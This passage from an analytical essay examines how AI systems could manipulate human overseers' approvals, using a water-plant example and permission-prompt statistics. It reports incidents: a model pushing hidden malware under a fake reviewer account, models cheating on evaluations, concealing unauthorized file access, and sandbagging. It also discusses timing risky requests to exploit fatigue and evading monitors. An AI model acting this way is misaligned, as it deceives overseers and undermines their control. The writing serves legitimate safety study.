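The disclosure also harmed the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are not talking to bots. Like the engineer in version C, a member who now reads a fair argument from a real person has no way to know that it is genuine.

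### Why users approve 97 per cent of requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent.

An approval rate cannot show how carefully people are checking. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, has the same 97 per cent approval rate as a careless user who refuses one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

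Trust is one explanation for a high approval rate. Most commands are routine, and someone who has learned this can reasonably approve them quickly. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often. They seem to have stopped checking every step and instead watch for problems.

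The evidence for fatigue is stronger. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The experimenters had changed the text themselves, so the testers approved the command through inattention, not because the agent steered them. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic was also making the case for "auto mode", which replaces most requests with an automated checker that caught 89 per cent of the same commands.

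Independent research suggests the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and reports that over time they approved more often and scrutinized the code less. Better code could explain some of the rise in approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

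Some requests are also too obscure to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. People are much more critical of requests they can understand. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. The engineer's decision about a filter is closer to a plan than to a line of code, so the 97 per cent figure probably overstates how readily she would approve.

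Steering is harder to assess, because no published figure shows how many approvals depend on the way an agent words or times its requests. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated checker so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. Human users usually see those explanations. An agent's persistence may also wear users down. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. This resembles the teenager's nagging for a phone, though agents are designed to look for alternatives and often have good reason to.

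When people approve requests without paying attention, their approval is poor evidence, but the party asking for permission does not control the decision as it would through manipulation. An agent that exploits the inattention does gain that control. If people refuse 17 per cent of dangerous requests early in a session and 5 per cent later, an agent rewarded for approvals could learn to save its riskiest requests until late in the session. Nobody has reported an agent that does this, but it would be version B in another setting.

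A checker that replaces the user still has to judge what the user permitted. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, the checker missed 17 per cent. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to more than they had meant. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's history. Demski's robot would face the same difficulty whenever it inferred consent.

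### Cases that leave no record

Manipulation is recorded only if someone recognises it and reports it. Suppose an AI system manipulates people 1,000 times. If they recognise one case in 20 and report a tenth of those, they will make five reports. If the system gets better at manipulation and they recognise only one case in 200, they will probably make one report or none at the same reporting rate. Fewer reports could therefore mean that manipulation has become rarer or more skilful.

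The absence of reports is decent evidence against frequent, clumsy manipulation but almost no evidence against skilful manipulation. If each manipulative act had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, 100 of them would all stay hidden less than 1 per cent of the time. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, all 100 would stay hidden about 90 per cent of the time.

The known cases were discovered for reasons that would not apply to skilful manipulation. The flattery in GPT-4o was blatant, and the Zurich researchers disclosed what they had done. Sharma and colleagues could detect harm only if signs of it appeared in the same conversation, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. For example, those figures would not include a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it a month later.

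The evidence is also limited by who can access the data. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on either analyses published by AI companies, which often address the companies' own questions, or public collections of conversations, which may not represent ordinary use. Anthropic, which describes this problem itself, ran a pilot programme that let three outside institutions conduct their own studies of how Claude is used. Even with full access, researchers would not detect a manipulative choice that looked like an ordinary one.

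None of this is evidence that successful manipulation is common. If both reports and silence count as evidence of manipulation, the claim cannot be tested. Better evidence has to come from methods that don't rely on the target to complain. In Anthropic's planted-command test, for example, the experimenters knew how many dangerous requests people had seen, so they could count how many people missed. The city could do something similar by occasionally sending the engineer a proposal it knew to be unsafe, with a safeguard to stop the change if she approved it. That would measure how often she catches a bad proposal, but it would reveal manipulation only if the test proposals reproduced the system's own choices of wording and timing.

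## Whether partial assurance against manipulation is enough

Logs, outside reviewers and planted proposals would all make it harder for the scheduling system to steer the engineer, but none would make it impossible. The city can therefore have only partial assurance, which rules out some forms of manipulation or makes manipulation less likely. Whether that is enough depends on what the city wants from her approval. Partial assurance can preserve some of the approval's value as evidence, because evidence can be stronger or weaker, but permission does not come in degrees as easily.

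### What manipulation does to the evidence

The figures in this example are invented. The system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are good. Without manipulation, the engineer approves 95 per cent of the good proposals and 10 per cent of the bad ones. When the system manipulates her on every bad proposal, she approves 90 per cent of the bad ones.

| Situation | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal is good |
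|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |
| Manipulation with every bad proposal | 855 | 90 | 90.5% |
| The same, but a check blocks 80% of the attempts | 855 | 18 | 97.9% |
| The system uses only methods that the check misses | 855 | 90 | 90.5% |

A proposal has a 90 per cent chance of being good before the engineer sees it, and her approval raises that only to 90.5 per cent. The third row is for a check that rejects any proposal in which it detects manipulation. If the check instead removed the manipulation and let her judge the proposal as usual, she would approve 8 of those 80 bad proposals, and the figure in that row would be 97.0 per cent.

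The difference between the last two rows comes from how the check fails. If it misses a random fifth of attempts, whatever the method, the system gains nothing by changing methods. It could still gain by persisting, because with three attempts at the same bad proposal it would have a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one past the check. But suppose the check always catches four methods and never catches a fifth. Training that rewards approval will then favour the fifth method, even if nobody intends it to, because the other four are never rewarded. The number of blocked attempts would also fall to zero, and the city might take that as proof that the check had worked.

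Mere doubt about the system's honesty does much less damage. If the city thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the system manipulates in this way and a 95 per cent chance that it is honest, an approved proposal has a 98.4 per cent chance of being good. So in version C, where the engineer can't tell whether the message is fair, her approval can still be good evidence. But the 5 per cent is hard to justify. The 98.4 per cent is also an average across two very different cases, since she will approve about 10 bad changes if the system is honest and about 90 if it manipulates.

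### Gaps, and who has to find them

The last row of the table illustrates, on a small scale, the warning in Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* that missing some methods of manipulation "can easily be catastrophic". Unlike most faults, manipulation affects the people who would have to repair it. A system that manipulates its trainers can lead them to make it worse while becoming more confident in it.

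In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed how good a defence would need to be if people's own AI systems screened the messages they receive. An attacker's AI might write many messages and send the one it expects to mislead the reader most. Christiano thinks that recognising such a message takes about as much sophistication as producing it, because an equally capable defender could make the same prediction about its effect. If so, the engineer and any checker much weaker than the system would struggle to recognise manipulation, but a checker of equal ability would have a fair chance.

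That checker would not always have to block the message. In Christiano's simplest case, an AI treats a person's judgement as evidence of what she would conclude after ideal deliberation. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it can allow for the message's effect, so the attacker can't predictably shift its estimate. At the plant, a checker that knew how the engineer's approvals rise towards the end of a shift would give a late approval less weight and ask her again in the morning. This corrects how the checker uses the approval as evidence, but the system still engineered that approval, so it gives no permission, however accurately the checker discounts it.

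Dai described a subtler attack, in which an AI holds what seems like a normal conversation about right and wrong but picks its words to lead the person to a chosen conclusion. If nobody knows how to tell good reasoning from bad on such a question, the defender can't point to the error. The defender also sees only the message that arrived, not the ones the attacker decided against sending. Christiano expected a defender to notice after several messages that the errors kept pushing in the same direction. To notice this, the defender needs the whole record, like the analyst who plots a year of the engineer's approvals against her hours. Dai also pointed out that a cruder filter, which flags whatever a person would not normally say, will flag honest changes of mind too.

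### Checking a judgement with the same judgement

Suppose the engineer becomes suspicious and reviews her own approvals from the past year. If the system has taught her that a good plant runs lean, she will judge each decision by that standard and find most of them sensible. A colleague who has read the same requests for just as long may agree with her. The city's decision about what an auditor should look for is circular in the same way if its idea of what can go wrong comes from the system's reports.

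The system has seldom influenced everything that people could use to check it, though. It did not write the operating standards that the plant used before installing it, and it has no influence over a laboratory that tests the water. An engineer from another city will not have spent two years reading its messages. Checks like these are worth more than further reflection. They are also worth more than several checks that share a weakness, because, as Rost argues, those tend to fail together.

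Trust makes the problem worse. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a politician whose AI assistant falsely reports that a longtime adviser is working against them. The assistant has been right about many surprising things, and when the politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. A think-tank report, letters from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to confirm the accusation, but they trace back to AI. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the assistant supplies the weakest it can find.

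The essay deliberately assumes an AI that is trying hard to deceive and a government that has taken no precautions, so it does not describe existing systems. But its main point does not depend on such an extreme scenario. The politician has no more reason to doubt the false claim than the earlier ones, and trusting a source with an excellent record is usually sensible. An engineer who double-checks one claim in 20 has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single false one. Checking every claim would catch it, but would also remove much of the reason for having the system. The essay adds that officials who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly than those who rely on it, and may lose out to them.

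### Why incomplete protection may still be enough

People can never be certain that others are not manipulating them. A patient cannot prove that her surgeon's calm manner did not sway her, and a juror cannot prove that a barrister's voice did not. If permission required such proof, nobody would ever have permission to do anything. It would be odd to demand this certainty from machines when no human relationship can supply it.

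People vary, so the harm done by human manipulators is scattered. Suppose 100 cities each employ a human scheduler who has a 5 per cent chance of being manipulative. About five cities will have a problem, and they can compare their results with those of the other 95. If all 100 cities instead use the same AI model, which has a 5 per cent chance of being manipulative, there will most likely be no problem anywhere. But there is a 5 per cent chance of a problem in every city at once, with no honest scheduler for comparison. The expected number of affected cities is the same in both cases, but the second warrants much stronger precautions.

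A defender of partial assurance can also say that legitimacy comes in degrees. An election in which a few voters received misleading leaflets is less legitimate than a clean one but far more legitimate than a rigged one. A plant with a reliable log and outside audits has a better claim to act on its engineer's approvals than a plant with neither. This seems right about institutions, and influence over a single decision also comes in degrees, which is why Faden, Beauchamp and King ask only for substantial freedom from control. But a small amount of influence is different from a small chance of complete control. An approval that the system nudged very slightly may well be valid, but if there is a 5 per cent chance that an approval was produced entirely by manipulation, it is still either valid or not, and the 5 per cent measures only the city's uncertainty about which.

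Demski hopes that small faults would shrink over time. He compares his proposal to Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible system should help people find and fix the ways in which it falls short. In Demski's version, the AI would help people improve its first rough idea of fair reasoning. People could therefore start with partial assurance, without a complete list of manipulative methods. Demski accepts that this requires a way to measure how good an approximation is, such that no approximation that scores well can go catastrophically wrong, but he does not supply one.

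Partial protection against manipulation may be enough if later reviews improve it, but manipulation can also affect the reviewers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a city's protection against manipulation by an AI system misses 20 per cent of manipulative methods. If each yearly review closes half of the remaining gap, the protection misses 2.5 per cent after three years. But if the missed methods also work on the reviewers and persuade them to drop a few rules as needless, the gap might instead grow by a quarter each year, reaching about 39 per cent after three years.

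Charlie Steiner, the commenter who objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, thinks the trouble with human values is more that they are underdetermined than that they are fragile. People's preferences conflict, as do their preferences about how to settle those conflicts, and slightly different starting points may lead to results that are unacceptable by each other's standards. There may therefore be no single endpoint to reach. Steiner does not conclude that the project is hopeless. He would stop demanding guarantees for each principle and instead make choices that seem legitimate at each step, perhaps using a method that is at least sure to converge on some result.

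His objection is weaker for the water plant than for an AI that helps people decide what sort of future they want. Engineers disagree about how much spare capacity is prudent, but hardly any would call it fair to hide the forecast. People can also use outside evidence to correct mistakes at the plant, since they can agree that water is cloudy whatever their theory of legitimacy.

### Limiting what an approval can do

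The city can also reduce what it loses when its protection fails. Suppose each good change saves $1,000 and each bad one costs $50,000. Without manipulation, the city gains $355,000 from the 1,000 proposals in the earlier example. If the system manipulates and the check blocks 80 per cent of its attempts, the city loses $45,000, even though 97.9 per cent of the changes it approves are good. With the same approvals, the city would gain money if bad changes cost slightly less.

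Now suppose the city has no check, but allows only changes it can undo within a few hours, so that a bad one costs $5,000. Even if the system manipulates the engineer into approving every bad proposal, the city gains $405,000. The limit also works against methods of manipulation nobody has thought of, because it does not rely on detecting them.

For this to work, something has to reveal a bad change in time to reverse it. That should not depend on the engineer alone, since the system could also manipulate what she believes about the results. A sensor that turns the fourth filter back on when the water becomes cloudy would be better. Some actions cannot be undone, however, and many small reversible steps could use up the plant's reserve without anyone having decided to give it up. A limit reduces how much the system can do without permission, but it does not make a manipulated approval valid.

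The city could also remove some of the system's choices by holding every request until nine in the morning and printing it on a form with the risks at the top. This would prevent the late request in version B even if no one had recognised it as manipulation, but the system would still choose which facts to put on the form.

### Permission or only an excuse

Suppose that the city has done all this and is 99 per cent sure that a particular request was fair. If it was fair, the engineer authorised the change despite the remaining doubt, but if the system steered her, she did not authorise it, however sure the city is. Similarly, a pharmacist who checks the signature on a skilfully forged prescription and fills it has acted reasonably and deserves no blame, but no doctor prescribed the drug. A high probability that a request was fair gives people a good excuse for acting on the approval, but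 it does not create the permission.

The distinction between an excuse and permission matters once somebody discovers the manipulation. If the staff who closed the filter had only an excuse, the city should reverse the change where it can, tell the people affected and remove the approval from the system's record. If they had permission, the city could leave things as they are and be more careful next time. A manager who could have read the log in five minutes but did not bother has a poor excuse, and the supplier of a system that steers people can hardly excuse itself by saying that most of the system's messages are fair.

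Partial assurance still seems acceptable for third parties who rely on an approval in good faith. The city council could adopt a rule that an approval counts as authorisation for them if it has passed certain checks, much as *Etridge* protects a bank that has taken reasonable steps. The staff would then have a right to proceed, not just an excuse, and a plant could hardly run without something like this rule. But their right would come from the council's decision, not the engineer's judgement, so it would have little force if the system had steered the council into adopting the rule. The rule also should not protect the system itself or its supplier, because the system could then gain permission through any manipulation skilful enough to pass the checks.

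### What particular safeguards rule out

Independent advice works well against manipulation that depends on controlling everything a person hears. It helps little if the adviser reads only the system's summary, and not at all if the adviser is the system itself. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well models could attack simulated company networks, with the model developers' protective filters turned off. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook real software developers for targets. It sent one of them a code change containing hidden malware, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. Another user publicly flagged the code as malicious, and the developer refused it. An overseer who wants a second opinion must therefore be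 able to verify who is giving it.

Honest disclosure would defeat manipulation that relies on a hidden aim, provided people understood it. The "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment suggest that people may not understand such disclosures. Asking the system about its aim is also unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five sometimes cheated, and when asked, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think that they were trying to deceive anyone. The supplier could provide better disclosure by telling the city what it had rewarded the system for in training. If the engineer had known that version B's system was rewarded for approvals, she would have had good reason to open the attachment.

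A second AI can catch what a tired person misses, and it need not be perfect to help. The barking dog in the AI Watchdog experiment reduced how often people followed steered suggestions. But *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that a critic must be both willing to expose the first system and in a position to do so. The essay recommends positioning AI systems with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies and report them convincingly to people. It also advises against large shared memories, which copies of one system could use to coordinate. It leaves open what people would do if two trusted systems argued in front of them. They might work out who was right, stop trusting both, or pick a favourite. A critic therefore rules out the most manipulation when it can direct the engineer to something she can check, such as the forecast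 in the attachment.

Researchers can sometimes examine the computation inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. While testing early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic caught the model inserting code that gave it permission to edit a file it should not have been able to access. The model then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that internal patterns associated with "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and that a tool that translates such patterns into words produced "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic said that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

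This is impressive evidence that a misleading explanation need not defeat every check. Inspecting a model's internals works best when the model represents what it is doing as deception. A system that has learned that requests made late in a shift succeed might have an internal pattern for the end of the shift but none for manipulation. The city also could not carry out the inspection itself unless its supplier gave it access to the model.

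In May 2026, AISI researcher Jordan Taylor gave his personal view that current oversight is "pretty decent", since people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things and can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of having. He also warned that this might be oversight on "easy-mode". In December, an AISI report with Taylor as first author, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected.

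### Thresholds and safety cases

Some developers promise to take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets such a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

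The manipulation threshold addresses a different problem from the engineer's. The framework lists it under misuse, meaning harm by people who use a model's abilities, and applies it only to harm on a very large scale. A system that steers its own overseer is closer to another of the framework's levels, for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". That level requires a risk assessment but not the more formal safety case needed for the manipulation threshold. A threshold only determines when the company must look harder and add protection; it does not itself block manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes several of this version's changes but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability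 to anyone else.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess. The code has the advantage of being backed by a public authority. But systemic risks are by definition large, so a few unsafe filter changes in one city would probably not qualify.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilful humans and a basic awareness of its situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them.

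Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in Google DeepMind's case that Gemini was unable to scheme, and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than it could.

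The reviewers also questioned whether a model would need exceptional stealth. The safety case assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. But in 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases one bad change got through although nobody was hiding anything, and a manipulated approval would also let a bad change through.

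Their criticism most relevant to partial assurance is that the case relies on human overseers, who are subject to automation bias, fatigue and time pressure, and whom a model can manipulate through its outputs. A safety case that relies on an overseer to catch a scheming model therefore has to show separately that the model could not manipulate the overseer, or it assumes part of what it is supposed to establish.

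Barrett and colleagues praise Google DeepMind for publishing the safety case and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment. Their review is perhaps the best argument for safety cases, because outsiders with almost no special access could find the weak steps. A city that asked its supplier for a safety case about manipulation could at least see which methods the supplier had considered.

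### Models that suspect a test

Most of these safeguards depend on tests at some point, and a test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which, in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, considered whether it was being evaluated.

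A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures, which come closer to showing whether this awareness affects behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, readings of the model's internal state connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how large the effect on behaviour is, or even whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

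An invented example shows how much it could matter if a system can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose the city thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new system is manipulative, and that a test would expose 90 per cent of manipulative systems and never flag an honest one. If the system passes, the chance that it is manipulative falls to about 1 per cent. But if a manipulative system would recognise the test and behave honestly 8 times in 10, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

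Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests. Newer models behaved better in AISI's tests after the July incident with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models suspecting they were being tested.

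Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July test and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The city therefore has good reason not to install a system that manipulates an imaginary engineer, but less reason to trust one that treats her fairly.

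Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on transcripts of real work. The water plant could go further by using the system's ordinary requests about real filters. A person with no stake in the answers would rewrite a random half of these requests before the engineer saw them. If she approved many more of the originals than of the rewritten ones, the city would know that the system's wording was affecting her decisions, though it would still have to find out whether the wording misled her or merely explained things better. Because the requests would be real, the system could recognise the test only if it learned about the rewriting from the plant's records.
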